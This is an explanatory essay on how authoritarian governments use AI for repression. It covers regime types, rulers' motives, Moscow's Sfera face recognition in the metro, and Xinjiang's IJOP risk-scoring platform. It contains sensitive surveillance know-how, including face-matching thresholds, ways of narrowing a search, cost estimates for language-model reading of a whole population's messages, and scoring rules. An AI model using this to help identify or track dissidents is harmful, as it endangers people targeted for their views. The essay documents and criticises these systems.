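# AI-empowered authoritarian states, and whether their governments' intentions matter for the risk

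## Authoritarian rule and the question of intentions

An authoritarian regime is a government that limits political competition and is not accountable to voters or independent courts, though it may leave much of private life alone. Running one has always taken many people to watch the public, identify opponents, censor their writing and enforce orders against them. Artificial intelligence can now do part of this work. Political scientists call it digital repression when a government uses AI or other digital technology to monitor, censor, intimidate or punish people for political ends. People disagree about how dangerous a government with such tools becomes, and about whether the danger depends on what its rulers want.

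### Democratic, authoritarian and totalitarian government

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which runs the largest data project on democracy, classifies the world's governments every year. It defines an electoral democracy as one where elections are free, fair and recurring, all adults can vote, parties can form and compete, and the winners actually hold power. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that can check the executive, and a rule of law that protects everyone's civil liberties equally. Anything short of an electoral democracy is an autocracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About six billion people, 74% of the world's population, live in the autocracies, and 7% live in liberal democracies. Because 21 countries are so close to the dividing line, the true number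 of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105.

"Autocracy" covers very different kinds of rule. In 1964 the political scientist Juan Linz, who was studying Franco's Spain, argued that a stable type of government existed between democracy and totalitarianism, with a logic of its own. Linz and Stepan, in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, compare the types on four dimensions:

| | Democracy | Authoritarian regime | Totalitarian regime |
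|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Parties compete freely, and the law protects independent groups | Little political competition, but often a good deal of independent business and social life | One party holds a monopoly and has uprooted almost every rival organization |
| Ideology | Commitment to fair procedures and minority rights | No elaborate ideology, only a looser "mentality" | An elaborate doctrine that promises a reachable utopia |
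| Mobilization | Citizens organize themselves | Little, except at some points in the regime's development | Compulsory organizations, and hostility to private life |
| Leadership | Free elections and constitutional limits | A leader or small group, within vague but fairly predictable limits | No defined limits, and great unpredictability even for insiders |

Totalitarian government can be treated as the extreme form of authoritarian government, in which the regime also imposes an ideology and tries to control nearly all of private life. Linz treated it as a separate type, but the simpler classification loses little. Totalitarian regimes are rare. Of the 125 countries that were not steady democracies between 1978 and 1987, Linz and Stepan found only nine that had the worst possible score on political rights and civil liberties in every year. They thought "authoritarian" was too broad a label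 to be useful for the other 116, so they added further types, such as the "post-totalitarian" regime of Hungary in the 1980s, where the party's leading role still could not be challenged after many other controls had loosened.

### Authoritarian practices

A country's place in a table like this one is not enough to establish how its government behaves in any particular case. Glasius (2018), in *Taking off the blinkers*, complains that political scientists can call a whole state democratic or authoritarian but have no good word for what an elected government does when it escapes scrutiny. Glasius proposes looking at authoritarian practices, which are organized patterns of action that sabotage a political actor's accountability to the people it controls by cutting off their access to information or disabling their voice.

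Much of the definition depends on the word "pattern". Glasius does not count Donald Trump's boast about the size of the crowd at his 2017 inauguration, because it was neither sustained nor consequential enough. The claim that millions of illegal migrants had voted does count, because the president, a spokesman and a senior adviser all repeated it and an official investigation followed. Glasius's example of disabled voice is Hungary's 2010 media law, which set up a board under the governing party's control that could fine broadcasters ruinous amounts. The board did not formally censor anyone, but broadcasters grew more cautious.

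In the *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere Prologue* (2018), Glasius distinguishes illiberal practices, which infringe on a person's autonomy and dignity, from authoritarian ones, which sabotage accountability. The main example, the US National Security Agency's secret mass collection of data, comes from a democracy. Collecting someone's messages arbitrarily is illiberal, while hiding the programme from the public that is supposed to control it is authoritarian.

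*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems from conception to use, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found features that make authoritarian practices easier, such as pooled administrative data for the police and safeguards that operators can ignore, under both democratic and autocratic governments. This is good evidence that such features can occur under either type of government, but six cases, chosen partly because enough public documents existed, cannot show whether they are equally common under both. The type of regime may also matter more once a system is in use. The only one of the six that officials are confirmed to have dismantled was a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, in a liberal democracy, and they did so after a series of bias audits.

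### The ruler's three problems

Whatever a ruler wants to do with power, the ruler has to keep it. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, reduce this to knowing what subjects and elites are doing or planning, influencing how they behave, and influencing what they believe. Put in terms of what can go wrong for the ruler, there are three problems: finding out who is hostile, stopping the hostile from coordinating, and keeping elites and enforcers loyal. (Enforcers are the soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's orders and can refuse them.)

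Repression makes it hard for a ruler to find out who is hostile, because people hide their real political views from pollsters, officials and sometimes even neighbours, out of fear or prudence. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification. The traditional remedy was informers, who were expensive. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens. Most dictatorships could never build a network on that scale. A ruler who cannot tell opponents from bystanders can still repress, but only indiscriminately, which can drive bystanders into the opposition.

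Opponents of an authoritarian ruler face a coordination problem. A lone protester can be imprisoned, but a hundred thousand may bring down the government, so each person's willingness to protest depends on how many others are already protesting. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why some major revolutions surprised everyone. He argued that a government that looks stable can lose its support after the opposition appears to grow only slightly.

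Suppose ten people all privately detest the government. One has nothing left to lose and will protest alone. The next will join once one person is protesting, the next once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up in the square. But if the person who was waiting for two others waits for three instead, the protest stops at two people, and the police arrest them both. Public opinion is practically the same in the two cases, and an observer would have seen an empty square the day before in both.

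This is why rulers work so hard to hide discontent and keep organizers apart. They ban associations, censor the press, arrest the people who would act first and, more recently, shut down the internet. They also buy off some groups and set others against one another. Schlumberger and colleagues point out that persuasion would require the fewest resources, since a population that fully believed the regime's story would need no policing.

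Rulers also depend on the loyalty of their allies. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik separates a ruler's conflict with the masses from the conflict with the allies who share power. He argues that the second is so dangerous because no independent authority can enforce a bargain between the ruler and those allies, and because violence is always available as a last resort. The allies' only real protection against a ruler who wants to take their share of power is the threat to remove the ruler. A few rulers, Stalin among them, gather so much power that this threat is no longer credible, but most do not.

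In December 1989, Romania's government failed to handle any of the three problems, and it fell within days. After riots in Timișoara, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. He had evidently misjudged the mood. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him and demanded that he step down. He offered higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army then refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and soldiers executed him and his wife after a summary military trial.

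### How regimes have fallen

Romania was not typical of its period. Of the 198 authoritarian regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, by Frantz and colleagues' count, coups removed about a third and protests 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups removed about 9% of the regimes that fell and protests 23%, which tied protests with elections as the most common way for a dictatorship to end. Several of those elections, such as Guinea's in 2010, took place amid mass protest or in response to it, so the 23% probably understates the effect of protests.

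These are shares of the regimes that fell, so they do not measure how likely any particular regime is to fall or how often protests succeed. Most protests fail, and digital repression appears to make them less likely to start.

Svolik's figures show that authoritarian leaders are more likely to be removed by colleagues than by crowds. Of the 303 who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and for whom the manner of removal is clear, insiders removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. These figures differ from the picture above partly because of the period they cover, but mostly because Svolik counts leaders, who can fall while the regime survives. The Soviet regime, for example, continued after Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Crowds have become the greater danger to regimes themselves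 in this century.

The categories also overlap. Ceaușescu fell in a popular uprising, but the army's refusal to defend him left him defenceless. A ruler who could have replaced those soldiers with machines would have had a better chance of surviving that week, whatever the size of the crowd.

### Four kinds of motive

None of this depends on why the ruler wants to stay in power. A motive here means what a ruler ultimately wants to achieve. Seizing power or jailing a rival does not by itself reveal a ruler's motive, because a thief and a utopian both need power to get what they want. It helps to separate four kinds of motive: self-interest, ideological conviction, paternal care and malice.

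Most theories of dictatorship assume that rulers are self-interested, and self-interest takes at least two forms. Wintrobe (1990), in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, modelled a "tin-pot" dictator, who wants to stay in office as cheaply as possible and enjoy the palaces and Swiss bank accounts, and a "totalitarian" one, who wants as much power over the population as possible. (Wintrobe uses "totalitarian" for the leader's goal, while Linz uses it for a whole system of rule.) In the model, a bad economy leads the tin-pot ruler to repress more. According to *Purge to succeed* (1999), a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's later book, the totalitarian ruler represses more when the economy grows, because growth raises loyalty, which the ruler can convert into power.

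A ruler moved by ideological conviction wants to bring about a certain kind of society and would make personal sacrifices for it. In *Only In It for Power and Wealth?*, Thorsen (2020) set out to test how common such rulers are. Since every dictator professes high ideals, Thorsen looked mainly for behaviour that a purely selfish ruler would avoid: harming groups whose support kept the ruler in office, favouring groups that could offer nothing in return, stepping down voluntarily, and living modestly. Sani Abacha, who ruled Nigeria in the 1990s, showed almost none of this behaviour. He stole enormous sums from the state, and soon after he died the authorities stopped his widow leaving Nigeria with nearly forty cases full of cash. Thorsen's cases of real conviction include Julius Nyerere, the socialist president of Tanzania, and Pol Pot.

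Thorsen concludes that most dictators are not predominantly self-interested, and that most fall somewhere between self-interest and ideology. The evidence comes from biographies, expert judgements and a large set of obituaries, so individual classifications are open to argument. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that all dictators are motivated by money. Thorsen also finds that ideological rulers can be as violent as selfish ones, and are sometimes more so. Ideological fanaticism, the extreme case, combines absolute certainty with a division of people into good and evil and a readiness to use any means.

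Paternal care is the wish to do what is good for the people one rules, without letting them decide what that is. Thorsen counts it as a form of ideological motivation, but the two are worth separating because an ideologue may be willing to sacrifice his subjects for a doctrine. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore is the usual example. NZAE's *2B RED*, a newsletter from New Zealand's association of economists, lists him with the Sultan of Oman as rulers who are seen this way, and adds that their subjects typically have little say and few freedoms. Some of the officers in Thorsen's data, who took power to "put the country right" and then left, may also have had this motive.

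That leaves malice, which is wanting others to suffer for its own sake. Clear cases are hard to establish because a ruler who hates a group usually also has a theory of why it deserves to suffer. Thorsen classes even Hitler, the obvious candidate, as an ideologue. The Holocaust did not help him hold power, since its victims were largely irrelevant to his rule, and many people at the time did not know what was happening in the camps, so it did not even work as a way of ruling by fear. That argument rules out self-interest, but it does not show whether he acted from conviction or hatred, and there may be no fact that would.

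People disagree about whether the risk from a government with powerful AI depends on its motives. One view is that motives matter a great deal, and that the danger is such power in the hands of malicious or fanatical rulers. The other view is that the risk depends on what the government can do and who can stop it, because the danger is structural, meaning that it comes from incentives, competition and institutions and would remain largely unchanged if one actor behaved differently.

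## Identifying and tracking a whole population

A ruler who wants to know who is hostile can start by finding out who was where and who talked to whom, which is easier. To do this for a whole population, the state has to collect records of what people do, put a name to each record, join the records that belong to the same person, and search the result. Computers have done most of the collecting for decades. Machine learning then automated much of the naming, and language models can now do much of the searching, which used to require someone to read, listen or watch.

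The Moscow metro's face recognition system, Sfera ("Sphere"), is a useful example of these steps because detainees, lawyers and journalists have documented how the police use it.

### Collecting the records

Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026, covers five methods: monitoring social media, recognizing faces, copying the contents of phones, intercepting communications in bulk, and infecting devices with spyware. But much of the data used for surveillance comes from systems that people use for other reasons. A phone network has to track roughly where a phone is to put a call through. A transport card records where its owner got on, and a bank records what its customers buy.

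Russian law requires internet providers to install equipment that lets the security services monitor traffic in real time and obtain users' locations, according to *Surveillance of the population* by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). Border officials also question some Russians who return after a long absence, and may look through their phones, banking apps and social media accounts.

EUAA reports that by 2024 Russia had more than a million surveillance cameras in its cities, including about 230,000 in Moscow, a third of which fed a face recognition system. The press freedom group IPI puts the number of face recognition cameras in Moscow much higher, at more than 180,000, so the true number is unclear. Poorer regions have far less equipment.

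### From a face to a name

No two photographs of a person are identical, so software cannot look up a face the way it looks up a passport number. Instead, it finds the face in the picture, straightens it, and passes it through a neural network that outputs a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. In *Эксперт рассказал об уровне защищенности биометрической системы в метро Москвы*, a metro official told the state news journalist Попов (2026) that the payment system works with one "long, long vector" per face and that even the official's own staff have no access to the photographs. This protects passengers from a curious employee but not from the state, which can compare vectors just as well as pictures.

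To train the network, developers give it many photographs of people whose identity they know. They adjust it until two pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Comparing two faces is then simple arithmetic. For vectors $a$ and $b$, a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

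The similarity score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Whoever runs the system chooses a decision threshold, and the system flags anyone who scores above it. A low threshold wrongly flags more harmless people (false positives), while a high one misses more of the people the police want (false negatives).

The number of false positives also depends on how many faces the software searches. Suppose two strangers' faces match once in a million comparisons. Someone who tries to unlock a stranger's phone will almost certainly fail, because the phone makes only one comparison. But a search for one protester among 12 million residents will turn up about twelve wrong people. If the police use phone records to limit the search to the 30,000 people who were near the protest, they can expect 0.03 wrong matches. Specialists interviewed for OVD-Info's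 *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) believe that the Russian police can narrow their searches this way with phone billing or transport card data.

Scanning a crowd for wanted people is harder. If five million passengers pass through the gates in a day and the watch list has 10,000 names, the software makes 50 billion comparisons. The same error rate would produce 50,000 false alarms a day, and even a rate of one in a billion would produce 50.

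OVD-Info, a human rights group that gives legal aid to detained protesters, found similarity scores in some of the police files it examined. One file gives a score of 77.87% for the activist Dmitry Ivanov, who was wearing a medical mask, and another case, in Nizhny Novgorod, has a score of 78%. A lawyer who advises a digital rights group told OVD-Info that no rule specifies how high the score must be before the police can act on it. The chance that the police have the right person depends on how many other faces the software compared, so a score of 78% does not mean a 78% chance of a correct match.

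The reference photographs that police compared with images of protesters came mostly from passports, some of them no longer valid, and from the cards that entitle some residents to cheaper transport. Of the 164 people in OVD-Info's sample who learned that the police had pictures of them at a protest, only 16 had been photographed at an earlier detention, though many activists had assumed that the police were building their database by photographing people in custody. A person with no history of dissent can therefore be identified from a passport photograph.

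### Joining the records

A name becomes much more useful once the state can attach an address, a phone number and a list of acquaintances to it. This can be done by record linking, which means joining entries in different databases that describe the same person. It is easy when both entries contain the same passport number. When they don't, software can estimate from names, birth dates and addresses how likely the entries are to match. Movements can also link records. If a phone and a transport card are repeatedly recorded at the same stations at the same times, they probably belong to the same passenger. An early mistake carries through to every later link, so if the software matches a face to the wrong passport, it will also attach the wrong address and phone number to that face.

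Sania and colleagues report that Sfera draws on passport records and on databases from public services and local administration. They also note that part of the data used to train its face recognition models came from a doxxing app, which exposes people's private details. Moscow's police have also used cameras at apartment building entrances to find out where protesters live. An officer showed one man a picture from his own entrance and told him, "We know where you live."

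A government with facial recognition can use any list of names to find and stop people. In October 2025 police in the Moscow metro detained a 19-year-old who was contesting his conscription. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reports, citing the rights group representing him, that they took him to a conscription centre where about 20 other men were in the same position. The group told The Insider, an investigative outlet, that when a man appeals, the enlistment office sends his details to Moscow's system as those of an alleged draft dodger, and the police's software then flags him. If that is right, these men were flagged because they used a legal remedy against the state. A second rights group had documented several similar detentions.

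The police have done the same with migrants. In August 2026 they detained about 140 foreigners in the metro, all of them on an official register of people violating migration law, as Радио Азаттык reported in *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*. The raid took only a few hours, which Аргументы Недели's *Благодаря электронной системе распознавания лиц в московском метро за несколько часов задержали* (2026) attributes to face recognition.

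Iran shows that a government can enforce a dress code by linking records, even without recognizing faces. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iranian police and approved members of the public were using an app called Nazer to report cars carrying women without a headscarf. The user enters the number plate, the place and the time. The system looks up the registered owner and sends a text message warning that the police may impound the car. This requires only a vehicle register and a list of phone numbers, though the mission also described the use of drones and face recognition to enforce the dress code.

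### How the police have used Sfera

Moscow announced its face recognition network in 2017, when it had connected just over 3,000 of the city's 160,000 cameras. The metro introduced payment by face, called Face Pay, in October 2021. The city's transport department has called the metro's Sfera a video analytics system, although Sania and colleagues describe it as a payment system. The metro uses face recognition for both payment and video analytics. Its gates photograph passengers as they walk through, and software compares the pictures with a database.

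At first the police mainly used face recognition after protests. When supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny rallied in Moscow on 21 April 2021, the police largely left them alone, but over the following days officers began turning up at participants' homes, workplaces and lectures. OVD-Info counted at least 454 such delayed detentions in 2021, 363 of them connected with that rally. Moscow's courts received more than 180 cases in the week after it. The official count was about six thousand participants, and official counts are often too low, so those cases amount to at most about 3% of the participants. The police did not come for most participants, but none of them could know in advance whether they would be detained.

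After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the police began to detain people before protests. Reuters' 2023 investigation *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* describes the case of Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had stood alone in a square with a home-made anti-war poster. A little over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest and told him that the face recognition system had flagged him because of his activism. They released him without charge, then detained him again on his way home, and again in June, August and September.

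Chernyshov was one of at least 141 people detained preventively in 2022, by OVD-Info's count. (Sania and colleagues describe the 141 as people held for taking part in protests, which misses that the detentions were preventive, and that this was new.) Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. Police had held them for between ten minutes and 18 hours, mostly on national holidays or when anti-war feeling was high, and none had faced charges. Before their release, at least twelve had signed a document either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning.

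There is strong evidence that the system works roughly as police officers described it, although they might exaggerate what their cameras can do, since fear of the cameras is useful to them. Of the 29, 28 understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 heard the name Sfera or something like it. Police reached them within seconds or minutes of their passing the gates. In a separate case from 2021, police wrote in a report that a "Face Control" system at a metro gate had identified a local politician.

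Preventive detention deals with the ruler's second problem, stopping opponents from coordinating. Chernyshov is like the person in Kuran's example who will protest alone, and the police only had to keep him off the streets for a few hours on the days that mattered. They needed no mass arrests, and there was no trial for anyone to rally around. Sfera is less help with the first problem because it finds people who have already shown what they think, or who are on a list for some other reason, and cannot identify opponents who have stayed silent.

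It also makes mistakes. In October 2022 the metro system flagged the activist Yulia Zhivtsova as a draftee, and the police detained her. Human Rights Watch (2022) reports that they released her but charged her with "discrediting the Russian army". Of the 164 people in OVD-Info's sample, the police released 33 without a report. Some of these were probably cases of mistaken identity, but others followed technical faults, such as a video that would not play, so the 33 releases don't show how often the system misidentifies people.

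### Oversight and growth

Almost no outside checks limit how the police use the system. Sania and colleagues note that Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement from its restrictions. Courts seldom discuss the technology because police seldom mention it in their files. OVD-Info found only six rulings in protest cases from 2021 that referred to anything like face recognition. Moscow's city court has held that the centre storing the video has no names or biometric data and that the city's information technology department, which runs the centre, does not identify citizens. Yet an officer testified in another case that the department had sent footage along with a list of potential protesters.

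Judges did stop a few cases. Between January and July 2021, OVD-Info found six that courts had closed, all by the same judge on one day, and ten that courts had sent back to the police. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moscow's use of face recognition against a solo protester had violated the rights to private life and free expression. The ruling had little practical force because Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, the year before.

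The system has kept growing. In August 2026 Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, who was leading the ruling party's list in an election campaign, said that Sfera operated in 60 regions and had led to the detention of more than 30,000 wanted criminals in a year, according to Вести.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. In November he said it had found 18,600 wanted people and more than 2,300 missing people since 2021, according to *Собянин представил Путину ИИ-сервисы, помогающие управлять мегаполисом*, from the city's news agency, Агентство «Москва». The two figures for wanted people are compatible if the first covers all the regions and the second only Moscow. Neither figure separates people wanted for political offences from those wanted for other crimes.

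Lenta.ru's *Путин объяснил снижение преступности в Москве* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin also credited the cameras with reducing crime in Moscow. Sobyanin had said that car thefts, robberies and burglaries had fallen by a factor of tens, but he gave most of the credit to the police. The fall in crime does not show how much the cameras contributed, though they surely helped to some extent. A government that cared only about public order could have built much the same system, and once it existed, using it against protesters took little more than adding names to a list.

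EUAA notes that by August 2025 about 50,000 of St Petersburg's cameras had a function for recognizing ethnicity, which the authorities want to use to monitor gatherings of immigrants.

### The trade in surveillance systems

Moscow bought its algorithms from three Russian companies (NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian) and from Synesis, a Russian-Belarusian firm. Security forces in Belarus had already used Synesis's product, Kipod, to identify and track activists during the 2020 protests, and the United States and the European Union sanctioned the company as a result. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reports that Kipod's role in Moscow became known only when journalists obtained the contracts.

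American technology contributed too. Reuters found that at least three of the four suppliers had used chips from Nvidia or Intel. It found no suggestion that either chipmaker had breached sanctions, and both said they had stopped shipping to Russia in March 2022. The suppliers had also entered their algorithms in a US government testing programme, and one won $40,000 in prizes from an arm of US intelligence. The agency that runs the tests says taking part is not a seal of approval, but any buyer, including a police force, can use its published rankings to see whose software works best.

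China sells surveillance technology far more widely. An Associated Press investigation found that Chinese companies were supplying it to at least 150 countries, including cameras in Vietnam and citywide monitoring systems in Kenya. Such systems appeal to governments short of money because they cost less than hiring more police. The investigation also found that much of the technology derived from American designs. Polyakova and Meserole (2019) had already described China as the supplier of choice for illiberal regimes, and Russia as more willing to use information technology for influence campaigns abroad.

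Sales follow political ties. *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, an Oxford working paper, found that Chinese controls spread more easily to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, and Russian controls to former Soviet states. Both spread best to countries that were already authoritarian or partly so. A government without its own AI industry can therefore still buy the capability, but it then depends on a supplier for spare parts and updates.

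### Search by language models

Mass data collection is of little use if nobody can read the data. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass collection in 2013, the agency struggled to show Congress any results and could point to only one success, catching an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Keyword filters could already pick out messages containing a particular word, but they miss euphemisms and flag jokes, so people still had to read the messages they found.

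A language model can do much of that reading by going through each message once and writing a short note of the people, places and plans in it. Related models can describe video, such as a woman in a red coat handing out leaflets beside a fountain. A second network turns each note into a vector, so notes with similar meanings lie close together, just as pictures of one face do. An officer can then ask in ordinary language who has talked about going to the square on Saturday. The system finds the nearest notes, and the model reads the originals and summarizes them. Because the search matches meaning, it can find people who never used the word "protest".

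Ball argues that existing models could combine such sources, analyse them in real time and advise the police on whom to detain. His scenario is hypothetical and set in the United States, and nothing the Moscow police are known to have done required a language model. But such a tool would partly solve the problem Sfera leaves open, because people often tell friends things they would never tell a pollster.

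### What it would cost to read everything

Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. At that ratio, a country of 100 million people would have about 1.5 million spies. If each cost only 5,000 dollars a year, which allows for many part-time informers, the total would be about 7.6 billion dollars a year.

Suppose a language model reads roughly 20,000 words about each person every day. That is 27,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per person, or 2.7 trillion tokens a day for the whole country. At 10 cents per million tokens, the cost is $270,000 a day, or about $1 per person per year.

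The 10 cents is an assumption, but an estimate based on a published cost is close to it. The research group Epoch AI reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science had fallen from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents. If screening one person's day takes as much computing as ten such questions, the country would pay $400,000 a day, or $1.46 per person per year, which is about a fiftieth of the cost of the informers.

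Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Another year at that rate would cut $1.46 to 11 cents. The trend may not last, but most governments could already afford a dollar or two per person.

The calculation covers only the reading, and assumes that the state can obtain readable messages. Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can unscramble a message. A government that intercepts the traffic may still learn who contacted whom and when, but to get the words it has to ban the app, infect the phone or seize it, as Russian border officials do. Informers didn't face this obstacle because they heard conversations in person.

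Video is also much more expensive to process than text. Suppose each picture uses 500 tokens and a model processes one picture per second from each of Moscow's 230,000 cameras. At the same 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost about a million dollars a day, nearly four times as much as reading the messages of 100 million people, and storing the footage would cost extra. It makes more sense to run cheap face matching on everything and use the expensive model only on clips that someone has a reason to examine.

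Then someone has to act on the results. If the model flags one person in a thousand each day, it will produce 100,000 alerts a day in a country of 100 million. If each alert takes an hour to check, the state needs 12,500 officers working eight-hour days for checking alone. Many of the alerts will be jokes, quotations or cases of mistaken identity. Moscow's police can stop a passenger within minutes partly because they already have officers in the stations.

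## Predicting who will dissent

Moscow's police can pick a protester out of a crowd in the metro because they already know the person has protested. A government that wants to act sooner has to use records of people's other behavior to guess who is likely to become an opponent. Sania and colleagues use the term "anticipatory repression" for threatening or detaining people based on such guesses. The guess is often a risk score, a number that ranks people by how dangerous the government thinks they are.

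### From records to a score

The simplest score is a sum of points. In Xinjiang, the region in China's far west where most Uyghurs live, the authorities made residents fill in a form that scored them out of 100. The Uyghur poet Tahir Hamut Izgil took a copy with him when he fled in 2017, and the Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Population Data Collection Forms* explains the scoring. Residents lost ten points for each of ten facts: being Uyghur, being aged 15 to 55, being unemployed, holding a passport, praying daily, having religious knowledge, having visited any of 26 listed countries, having returned late from abroad, having foreign contacts, and teaching children at home. Those who scored 80 or more were classed as "trustworthy", those with 50 to 70 as "ordinary", and those with 40 or less as "untrustworthy". People in the last group were at high risk of detention in a camp.

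An unemployed 30-year-old Uyghur who has a passport, prays every day and knows something about Islam would lose 60 points and be rated untrustworthy. None of those six facts is a crime. Radio Free Asia's *China Launches Racial Profiling Campaign to Assess Uyghurs’ Security Risk* reports the case of Ibrahim Ismail, an 85-year-old who scored 50. One more deduction would have put him in the lowest group.

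A low number is bad on this form, so the decision threshold lies between 40 and 50. Whoever designed the form chose that line, and also decided that unemployment should count for exactly as much as daily prayer. A statistical model can estimate such weights from past cases instead. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the estimated probability that someone is a threat is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

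Each $x$ is 1 if a fact applies to the person and 0 otherwise, each $w$ is the weight of that fact, and $b$ sets the starting level. A computer adjusts the weights until the formula gives high probabilities to people who turned out to be opponents and low ones to everyone else. A neural network can do the same with thousands of facts and their combinations. Both methods need many known opponents to learn from.

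### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Xinjiang's police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects records from across the region, flags people and sends officials to deal with them. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it. The platform became central to a mass detention campaign that began in late 2016 and was justified by the government as counter-terrorism.

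Much of what is publicly known about how the platform works comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The group had obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The investigators could read the app's menus and source code, but they had no password and did not connect to the central servers, so they could not see how the central system decides whom to flag.

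The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints, the entry systems of housing compounds, and "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives data on parcels and electricity use, and from petrol stations, where drivers must swipe an identity card to fill up. Officials enter the rest during home visits, including people's height, blood type and religious practice. The platform links all of this data to the person's national identity number.

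Most of the rules that Human Rights Watch could reconstruct were simple conditions. For example, officers were to investigate if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. Other triggers were using an unusual amount of electricity, having a phone that had dropped off the network, staying abroad for a long time, and having a relative with a new phone number. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and marked 36 types of person for special attention. Officials were also to be suspicious of anyone who did not socialize with the neighbours or often avoided the front door.

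An alert reaches an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". If it concerns electricity use, it shows the meter reading and the dates of the unusual consumption. The officer visits, picks an explanation from a menu (new appliances, renovation, farming or no explanation) and records whether the police should look further. At a checkpoint, the code provides for three responses to a flagged person: collect information, hold for questioning, or arrest at once.

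Many people who stayed out of the camps lost their freedom of movement. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had spent several weeks in police detention. For a week after his release, he could go anywhere. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police told him that they updated their list every day and that he should stay away from public places. He asked if he should just stay at home, and the officer agreed that would be better.

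Officials detained two thirds of the people the platform flagged in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017, according to a leaked police bulletin published in translation as Inkyfada's *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019). Of the 24,412 people flagged, they sent 15,683 to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and criminally detained another 706. They put 2,096 under surveillance and could not detain 5,508 for the time being. Officials were to choose the measure by the weight of a person's tags, and several tags together meant a harsher one. China's government denies that such documents exist, but the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) says linguists and other experts have verified them.

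Other bulletins from the series give examples of the rules. Inkyfada's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) reports 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times on one identity card. Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) instructed officials to put a person in "concentrated training" and investigate further if they could not rule out suspicion. The decision threshold was very low, because officials needed only a lack of evidence in the person's favour.

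The result is visible in a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) analysed. One woman was listed because of four calls from a foreign number, and her entry records their length in seconds. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. Another woman was listed because she had visited Kashgar and spent a night in Hotan, both in 2013. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about a tenth of the people on the list, and accused none of these people of violence. About four in five of that tenth were listed because of a relative.

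Police and other officials made the final decision to detain, apparently without prosecutors or courts, so in principle they could have corrected the platform's mistakes. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes why they often didn't. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, recalled that officers were told "computers cannot lie". When the platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist who had visited her parents in Kazakhstan, her boss at first thought it was a mistake because she was a good person. Then he looked her up, found her name, and told her she would end up in the camps. But emails from Landasoft, which made software for the platform, show its engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly rated high-risk could go free.

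Officials soon used the platform's data for other purposes, such as vetting applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. CETC also built a version in Yinchuan, the capital of a region with many Hui Muslims, under a contract worth nearly $43 million. The repression in Xinjiang has lasted a decade, and Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) classifies it as crimes against humanity. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government and corporate records to trace the same surveillance architecture through Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong.

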